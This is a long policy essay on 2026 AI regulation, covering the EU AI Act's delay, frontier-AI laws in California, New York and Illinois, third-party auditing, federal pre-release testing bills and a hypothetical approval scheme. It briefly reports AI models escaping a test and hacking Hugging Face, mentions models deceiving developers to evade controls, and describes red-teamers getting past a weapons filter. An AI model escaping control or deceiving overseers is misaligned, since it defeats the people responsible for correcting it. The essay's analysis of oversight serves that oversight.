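Supporters of the delay said companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Many governments were late too. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for the law. Supporters also wanted to reduce paperwork, especially for smaller businesses.

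Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights called the wider package a retreat from existing protections. If a faulty hiring program rejects an applicant in 2027, the delay leaves that person without safeguards that were due to take effect in 2026. The delay also penalises companies that spent money to comply on time.

A short delay was reasonable, because a duty is hard to obey or enforce when nobody has agreed how to measure compliance. But the governments caused part of the problem by failing to appoint regulators. If standards and regulators are late again, companies will have good reason to expect another postponement.

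### Pressure from Washington

The Commission enforces the EU's technology laws and also negotiates trade on the EU's behalf. Because a fine on an American company can lead to tariffs on European cars or wine, commissioners have a reason to hesitate that an ordinary court would not have.

The Commission has hesitated at least once to penalize an American technology firm. In September 2025 it reportedly held back a fine against Google under ordinary competition law because its trade commissioner feared the effect on a tariff agreement. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation. That December the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. After the €890 million fine in July 2026, Soares reports, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it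 would pay "a very big price".

The Commission fined Google while new American tariffs were looming (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026), so trade threats have not stopped enforcement. They may have made fines smaller or later, but this is hard to prove because the Commission has wide discretion over their size and timing. An independent enforcement agency would reduce the conflict of interest, but Washington could still retaliate against the EU for the agency's decisions.

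Trump's complaint is more plausible for the DMA than for the DSA. Most DMA gatekeepers are American, whereas the DSA's list is much more mixed and the largest DSA fine was against a Chinese company. Even so, a threshold based on size will cover many American companies in any market they dominate.

### Does regulation hold Europe back?

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made the most influential version of the objection in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also noted that about 30 percent of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

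The best evidence of harm comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in 2018. In 2022, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. In 2024, Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European companies with similar American ones and estimated that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent. Some of the lost apps may have been careless with people's data, so users weren't worse off for losing every one of them, but rules like these are clearly expensive for small companies.

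Large companies also launch some products later in Europe. Meta released its social network Threads there in December 2023, five months after its American launch, and Apple released several iPhone AI features late, blaming the DMA. Apple has an interest in making the law unpopular, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay was necessary. Still, Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) includes delayed features and unclear benefits among the issues surrounding the law.

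Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, replied in 2024 that Europe lags for other reasons. Start-ups there have less venture capital, face harsher bankruptcy laws and deal with different languages and national rules, while the United States attracts more skilled immigrants. Draghi's report also describes several of these problems. The timing supports Bradford, because Google, Facebook and Apple's iPhone beat their European competitors years before the GDPR, when European platforms also operated under fairly light rules.

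The studies of the GDPR are weak evidence about the cost of the newer laws, because the GDPR applies to companies of every size. The heaviest duties under the DSA and DMA apply only above 45 million users, and few start-ups can afford to train a model that passes the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The objection is stronger against the AI Act's high-risk rules, which can apply to a ten-person company selling hiring software. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both the high-risk rules and those for general-purpose models. The Omnibus gave them most of what they wanted on high-risk systems but nothing on general-purpose models. Mistral signed the code of practice for general-purpose models despite having asked for the pause.

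## State laws for AI developers in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California passed its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, the three laws let a developer release a model without anyone's approval.

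### What the laws require

Legislators in New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

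The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

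| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
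| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that its own staff use.

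California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. In California, an employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Engineers in other jobs must rely on general whistleblower laws, as all employees in New York do.

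### Rules that developers write for themselves

A few duties apply regardless of what a developer's framework says. A developer must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, though it has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. In California and Illinois, it must not punish the protected employees for reporting. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must register and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it operates a frontier model.

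The other duties mostly require a developer to disclose information and follow its own plan. A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, so the state can penalise it for breaking a promise. This improves on the voluntary commitments that Rost rated as failing. But the developer decides how much risk to accept, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a framework rules out releasing any model that fails a bioweapons test. The developer could weaken that promise, release the model the next day and explain the change 30 days after making it, although its report on the new model would have to summarise the test results.

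Earlier bills were stricter. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, and a State Assembly committee analysis describes its replacement as "very light-touch". In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to align it with California's law. Hochul's objection was reasonable because a developer could not easily tell which risks a court would find unreasonable, but the legislature could have defined the ban more precisely instead of dropping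 it.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. If a thief copies a frontier model, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI probably would not have to report an accident like the one in July 2026, when two of its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The attack caused no known injuries. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that neither condition was met.

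The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become a problem too. It counts fine-tuning and other later training, but not the computing a model uses to answer a question, which can also improve its answers. A developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations could fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

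### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Divided over 92 days, that is about $128,000 a minute. The most New York could charge the company for a first violation would therefore equal

$1,000,000 / $128,000 per minute ≈ 8 minutes of revenue.

A later violation could cost it about 23 minutes' revenue. In New Mexico's privacy case against Meta, which a jury decided in September 2026, much smaller penalties per violation added up to billions of dollars because there were millions of violations. An AI developer, however, publishes only a few frameworks and reports a year. The penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a penalty for failing to do so.

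The laws probably put more pressure on developers through the records they create. All three leave people's other legal rights intact, so the parents of an injured child could use a published framework in court as evidence of the precautions the developer thought necessary. If the company had ignored its framework, the FTC or a state attorney general could also accuse it of deceiving customers. Staff who warn that a release would break the framework now have legal backing, and executives who overrule them risk leaving damaging emails for a future trial.

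Only California's law was in force during 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had an advantage in arguing about what the requirement meant because it had written the requirement. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

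Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of incidents. The summary will be anonymized, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible.

### Who chooses the auditor?

Illinois is the first state to require an annual third-party audit of large frontier developers. New York legislators removed such a requirement from their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

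From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor with relevant expertise and show the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, although developers can require that documents be read on site and forbid note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties on frameworks and disclosure. This includes checking whether the developer followed its own framework, but the auditor does not have to assess whether the framework was any good. The developer must publish the report but can first remove trade secrets and security details, and state officials have a right only to this redacted version.

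The developer also chooses and pays its own auditor. The best evidence on why that matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that were likely to pollute had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative in a two-year experiment on 473 factories, published in 2013. About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent technicians to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

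Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Technicians who measured again found that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was actually over. Their factories also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

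Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new rules worked, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, which gave owners a stronger reason to clean up than Illinois's penalties would. An auditor's judgement about an AI company is also harder to check than a smoke reading, which a technician can repeat at the same chimney a few days later.

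Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result and bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The assessor that found Facebook's privacy controls effective during the Cambridge Analytica affair was in a similar position. Illinois already plans to collect fees from developers to administer the law, so it could fairly easily collect the audit fees too and assign the auditors itself.

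Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose much deeper audits that would examine the whole company, including its security, the models its staff use internally and how executives make decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The leading developers should soon reach Level 2, which adds more access to confidential information and a review of the whole company. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at Levels 3 and 4. Findings would expire once the company had changed its models enough to make those findings unreliable.

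Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to supervise the auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation, like the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal. They warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may approve whatever it does, and they suggest that insurers, a regulator's pool or an industry levy could pay the auditors instead. They don't recommend any of these options because they think the evidence is still too limited. The Gujarat results seem good enough to justify at least a trial of a central pool.

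Finding enough auditors will be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluation groups, had between 21 and 50 staff. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model, which may discourage them from publishing harsh findings. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and similar organisations, so they stand to benefit if auditing grows, but they also know its weaknesses firsthand.

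### A market for regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a bigger role for private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate. They argue that governments can't write technical rules quickly enough, and that industry standards bodies have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

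Under their plan, elected governments would set the goals, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would work out how to achieve them and apply for a licence. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could inspect it, set requirements and impose fines. Developers could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but a regulator whose clients missed the government's goals could lose its licence. One regulator could hold licences from several states or countries, so a developer might answer to a single regulator while each government kept its own goals.

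Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as factories in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that a lenient regulator will lose its licence to prevent this. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials could compare accident rates after a few months. It would work much less well for biological weapons, because officials can't wait for an attack to find out which regulator was careless.

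For that case, Hadfield and Clark propose an expert group to judge whether a private regulator's attempts to provoke dangerous answers justify "high confidence" in a model. But the government would then need the kind of technical expertise it was supposed to lack. The market would also be tiny, because only a few companies build the most capable models. A private regulator that lost one client might lose much of its income. Regulatory markets look more promising for common uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, than for catastrophic risk.

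### Auditors as a political buffer

The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) gives a different reason for using outside auditors. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, he argues that they could provide some of the political independence that federal commissions lost in June 2026.

He cites two government actions against Anthropic that year. In February, after the company refused certain contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk and declared that military contractors could not do business with it. A federal court blocked these measures. In June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to them, which in practice forced it to withdraw the models from everyone. Anthropic said the order did not explain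 the security concern in detail. The public had to choose between trusting officials who would not disclose their evidence and trusting a company that was defending its own product.

A president could not dismiss the head of a private auditing firm by letter. If the firm had a long contract that officials could end only through a formal process, it could test models without daily political direction. It could also publish results that outsiders could compare with the government's claims. Wilf-Townsend thinks this arrangement would also help people who want stricter rules, because a future president might protect a favoured developer instead of punishing one.

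He concedes that private auditors have serious weaknesses. Besides the Gujarat study, he cites the credit-rating agencies whose generous ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and he accepts that a badly designed system could be worse than a good public agency. The government would still have to review threats to national security. Courts may also limit how much public power Congress can give private firms, which is a bigger problem for Hadfield and Clark's regulators than for auditors who only report.

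The buffer would be weak if a federal agency licensed the auditors, because the president controls the agency and could have it refuse to renew a critical auditor's licence. State licensing would avoid this. Wilf-Townsend notes that Connecticut is setting up a pilot programme for state-approved organisations that assess AI systems. But even a state-approved auditor could not have stopped Lutnick's order, and could only have told the public whether its own tests supported him.

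### The federal challenge

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, for example on the grounds that they conflict with federal rules or unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to National Law Review.

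An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The administration needs a federal statute, a valid rule made under one, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. That argument would not work against laws about catastrophic risk.

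The argument about interstate commerce fits the frontier laws better, since California's rules affect models used across the country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. The three AI laws also treat local and out-of-state developers alike, so the task force would probably lose.

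The FTC offered another theory in the policy statement it issued days after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump's order had told the agency to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The FTC's statute contains no such override, so the claim depends on implied preemption, in which a court finds that state and federal law conflict. For example, if a state made a lender's AI system report that two applicants were equally likely to repay a loan when its data showed otherwise, the lender could argue that it had to deceive people to obey the state.

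The theory hardly applies to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, whatever its merits in that example. These laws don't dictate a model's answers, and they forbid developers to mislead the public, much as the FTC does. Judges also no longer have to defer to the FTC's reading of its statute. The statement may still encourage companies to sue and make other states more cautious about passing laws.

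### One national rule or fifty experiments?

Supporters of a single federal rule point out that a developer sells the same model in every state. If many states wrote different rules, the developer might need several frameworks and several audits of the same work. A large state can also set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Threats such as biological weapons are national problems, and federal officials have access to classified intelligence about them that a state emergency office may not have.

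Lawyers disagree about how serious a problem the differences between state laws are so far. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three similar laws have created a national standard in practice. The second view is more accurate for now. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, and can use much of the same information for all three states. Compliance costs would rise much faster if states imposed duties that no single plan could satisfy.

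State officials reply that they acted because Congress did not. Newsom presented California's law as a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

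States can also try different rules and copy those that work. New York shortened California's deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois kept the shorter deadline and added audits. If the Illinois audits turn out to be formalities, other states can choose a better design without the whole country having made the same mistake. But states will find it hard to learn from these experiments if companies redact most of what the auditors find. States can also copy each other's weaknesses, as New York did when it dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases to match California.

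Only Congress can settle the dispute for good, and the bills before it differ in how much state law they would displace. Replacing the state laws would be reasonable if the federal duties were at least as strong and state attorneys general could still enforce them. The Illinois law already does something similar by letting a developer follow a federal law instead, but only if state officials find that the federal law has incident-reporting rules at least as strict and requires independent audits.

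## Federal proposals for testing and approval of AI models before release

In 2026, federal officials considered requiring AI developers to prove that their models were safe before release, but settled for a voluntary review. Ten days after President Trump signed the order creating that review, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require risky models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before developers released them. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that officials wanted to protect computer networks because models like Anthropic's Mythos might help attackers break into them.

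The draft order was much weaker than Hassett had suggested. According to Tech Policy Press, developers could choose whether to take part, and the only mandatory provision required the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Trump still cancelled the signing on 21 May, about an hour before it was due. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called him. *Trump killed his own AI order* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that Trump feared such a policy could weaken America's lead in AI.

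On 2 June President Trump signed a narrower version of the executive order. National security agencies will set a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, and the developer and the government can choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive it early. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* stresses that developers still decide when to release their models.

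### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company could not enforce the ban user by user. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

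The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) describes the little that the public learned before then. Another company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that officials had helped test the model beforehand and assured it that the model was safe, then later justified the ban with verbal evidence. The two sides negotiated in private, and Fable came back with tighter safeguards. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

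Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this a licensing system in disguise, and in some ways worse than FDA approval, because a drug company knows what evidence it must provide and can appeal a refusal. He also thinks the episode shows that companies that skip the voluntary tests will face retaliation, but his own account doesn't support that, because Anthropic says it did cooperate. More troublingly, the episode suggests that cooperation gives a developer no protection.

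Anthropic was accountable to officials under Bovens's definition, because they could judge its conduct and impose a severe penalty. But nobody had published a standard for them to apply, so Anthropic could not know in advance what would satisfy them. The public could not tell whether the officials had stopped a real danger, overreacted, or punished a company that had already quarrelled with the Defense Department.

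Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of test questions would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The government could still publish the level of ability that triggers a restriction, the name of the official who decides, the deadline and how to appeal. Anthropic asked for something similar in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

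### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed a federal process for testing and approving AI models before release. They circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, in June and introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the states use. It would put a new under secretary for AI security, chosen by the commerce secretary, in charge of most of the system.

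A developer's duties would grow with its size. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register. To register, a developer would only have to file its details and pay a fee, not obtain approval. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the under secretary.

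Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the verifier must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the company's staff use. It must report at least every six months, to the under secretary and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to say how it will address any problems, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

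However, a developer could release a model the day after its verifier called the safeguards inadequate. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or misleading the government, but not for rejecting the verifier's recommendations. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and only the secretary can stop the release.

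The bill allows the secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show the evidence. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. The secretary must give written reasons for a final order, publish it with any necessary redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term matters more than the fine of $10 million a day, which would be about 78 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

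This is a clear improvement on what happened in June, but the company would have to wait longer for court review than the June ban lasted. Unless it has a constitutional claim, it can't challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary issues a final one, which could take more than a month.

The bill would also bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause seems meant to prevent another improvised ban. But an official could avoid it by giving a different reason, such as ordinary national security, and the June directive might have been allowed for that reason. Congress could prevent this by applying the bill's procedure to any order that keeps a frontier model off the market for safety or security reasons.

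The bill's reporting duties are stronger than those in the state laws. A developer would have to report stolen model weights or "loss of control" within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered OpenAI's July accident, although the bill does not define "loss of control." The daily penalty is modest. A developer that broke a reporting or framework duty for a whole year would owe up to $365 million, about two days of Anthropic's revenue.

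The threshold is a bigger weakness. As with the state laws, a developer could stay below it by training more efficiently, and the under secretary could raise it but not lower it.

### What happens to state law

Much of the opposition to the June draft concerned preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

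The July bill would preempt state law on only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws against developers. State attorneys general could also enforce most of the federal duties. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, defends the bill as a uniform standard in place of a "fifty-state patchwork".

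Those three subjects make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The preemption clause has no delayed start date, but the federal duty to publish a framework begins a year after the bill becomes law. Developers might have no binding duty to keep a framework during that year. States could reply that the clause bars only "new substantive obligations", but it is unclear whether a duty already in force counts as new. Congress should keep each state rule in force until the federal rule replacing it takes effect.

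Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who knew the company was breaking its framework would have nothing to report until an incident happened, and the bill has no protection against retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, slightly overstates this gap in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, where it objects that whistleblowers have no way to report a breach.

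### Compulsory tests with no pass mark

Other plans would make testing compulsory without letting the testers refuse a model. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law had the same flaw of letting a company go ahead after a missed deadline, though Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, could reject an application before then.

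Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run the testing instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. Developers above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the testing before releasing a model, and would owe at least $1 million a day if they released one without doing so. The model would not have to achieve any particular result in the tests. The department would use what it learned to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing.

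Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the laboratories and government authority to block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Anthropic could probably handle these rules more easily than a new competitor could, which is a reason to examine them carefully but not to reject them.

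| Plan | Testing before release | Tester | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Voluntary, up to 30 days | National security agencies | None in the order |
| OpenAI's proposal | Compulsory, with a deadline | CAISI | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory | Energy Department | Only if the developer refuses to take part |
| FRONTIER Act | No separate test for each release, but regular assessments of very large developers | Licensed private verifier | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
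| Amodei's plan | Compulsory | Outside testers | Government could block risky training |

None of these plans amounts to approval before sale as drug companies know it.

### Is a model enough like a drug?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has long studied the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms, and several companies may share responsibility for one system.

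The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but people use a chatbot for everything from tax advice to poetry. No agency could test all those uses, but it would not need to if Congress limited the review to a few catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Courts and other regulators could continue to deal with bad tax advice. The agency would also not have to decide whether a model is useful, which is a large part of why drug trials are slow.

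Approval would have to apply to the whole system people use, not just the trained model. Fable 5 returned in July with new safeguards. Giving an approved model access to the internet or laboratory equipment could also make it much more dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" is a useful starting point. It includes releasing a model's weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment.

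Defining a passing result is harder. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause $1 trillion in damage. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 20, the expected damage is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody knows how to measure that probability, so a verifier paid by the developer could defend almost any conclusion. Congress or the agency should instead set limits on a model's capabilities, which testers can at least check.

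Unlike a drug, which can't hurt anyone until someone takes it, an AI model can do harm before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Thieves could also copy the model, or its developer could use it to build a stronger one that nobody had examined. Approval at release would come too late to prevent any of this. Drug law also has an earlier check, before the first tests on people.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers of the largest AI projects need approval before large-scale training and again before release, with the regulator monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador admits that it would be difficult to specify what makes a model ready, test it reliably and exempt safe models without much paperwork. The first approval is less certain than the second because a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It can only check the developer's security,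 its plan for tests during training and the results that would make the developer stop training.

The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, puts more weight on the information that approval would produce. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), it argues that drug regulation is valuable partly because it forces companies to produce information that would not otherwise exist. It accepts that methods for testing AI are immature but thinks strong regulation would encourage better ones. The history of drug regulation partly supports this, since controlled trials became routine after Congress required them in 1962. But researchers already knew how to run them by then, whereas nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a model has no hidden abilities.

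### One model, two gates

Suppose a law like Salvador's scheme is in force, and a developer called Harrow wants to train a model. Harrow files a plan describing how it will protect the weights and which tests it will run during training. The regulator finds that too many employees could copy the weights, so Harrow limits access. The regulator then approves the training run.

Four months later Harrow applies to release the model. The regulator recruits 300 biology graduates and asks them to plan a harmless procedure that needs some of the same skills as growing a dangerous virus. Half can use the model without its safeguards, and the rest can use only internet searches. Twenty-one people in the first group succeed (14 percent), compared with 18 in the second (12 percent). Allowing for chance, the model's true effect on the success rate could be anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points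 to a rise of about 10.

The model passes if testers must rule out a rise of more than 15 points, but fails on the same evidence if the limit is 5 points. The trial can't determine which limit is right, because that depends on how much risk the public should accept. Someone with public authority has to choose the limit before seeing the results.

Testers also try to get past the filter that blocks questions about weapons. On day 40 of the review, 3 of their 500 attempts work. Harrow repairs the filter, and 3,000 new attempts all fail. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for the true success rate at three divided by the number of attempts:

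3 / 3,000 = 0.1 percent.

If 10,000 people made similar attempts, up to about 10 might still succeed. Real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers, so the regulator requires Harrow to monitor use and report successful attacks.

It approves the model on day 75 for use through Harrow's own servers. Harrow may not publish the weights, because users could then remove the filter, and must apply again before connecting the model to laboratory equipment. If Harrow expected to earn $1 billion a month, the review has delayed about $2.5 billion in sales. This large cost is also why Harrow repaired the filter quickly.

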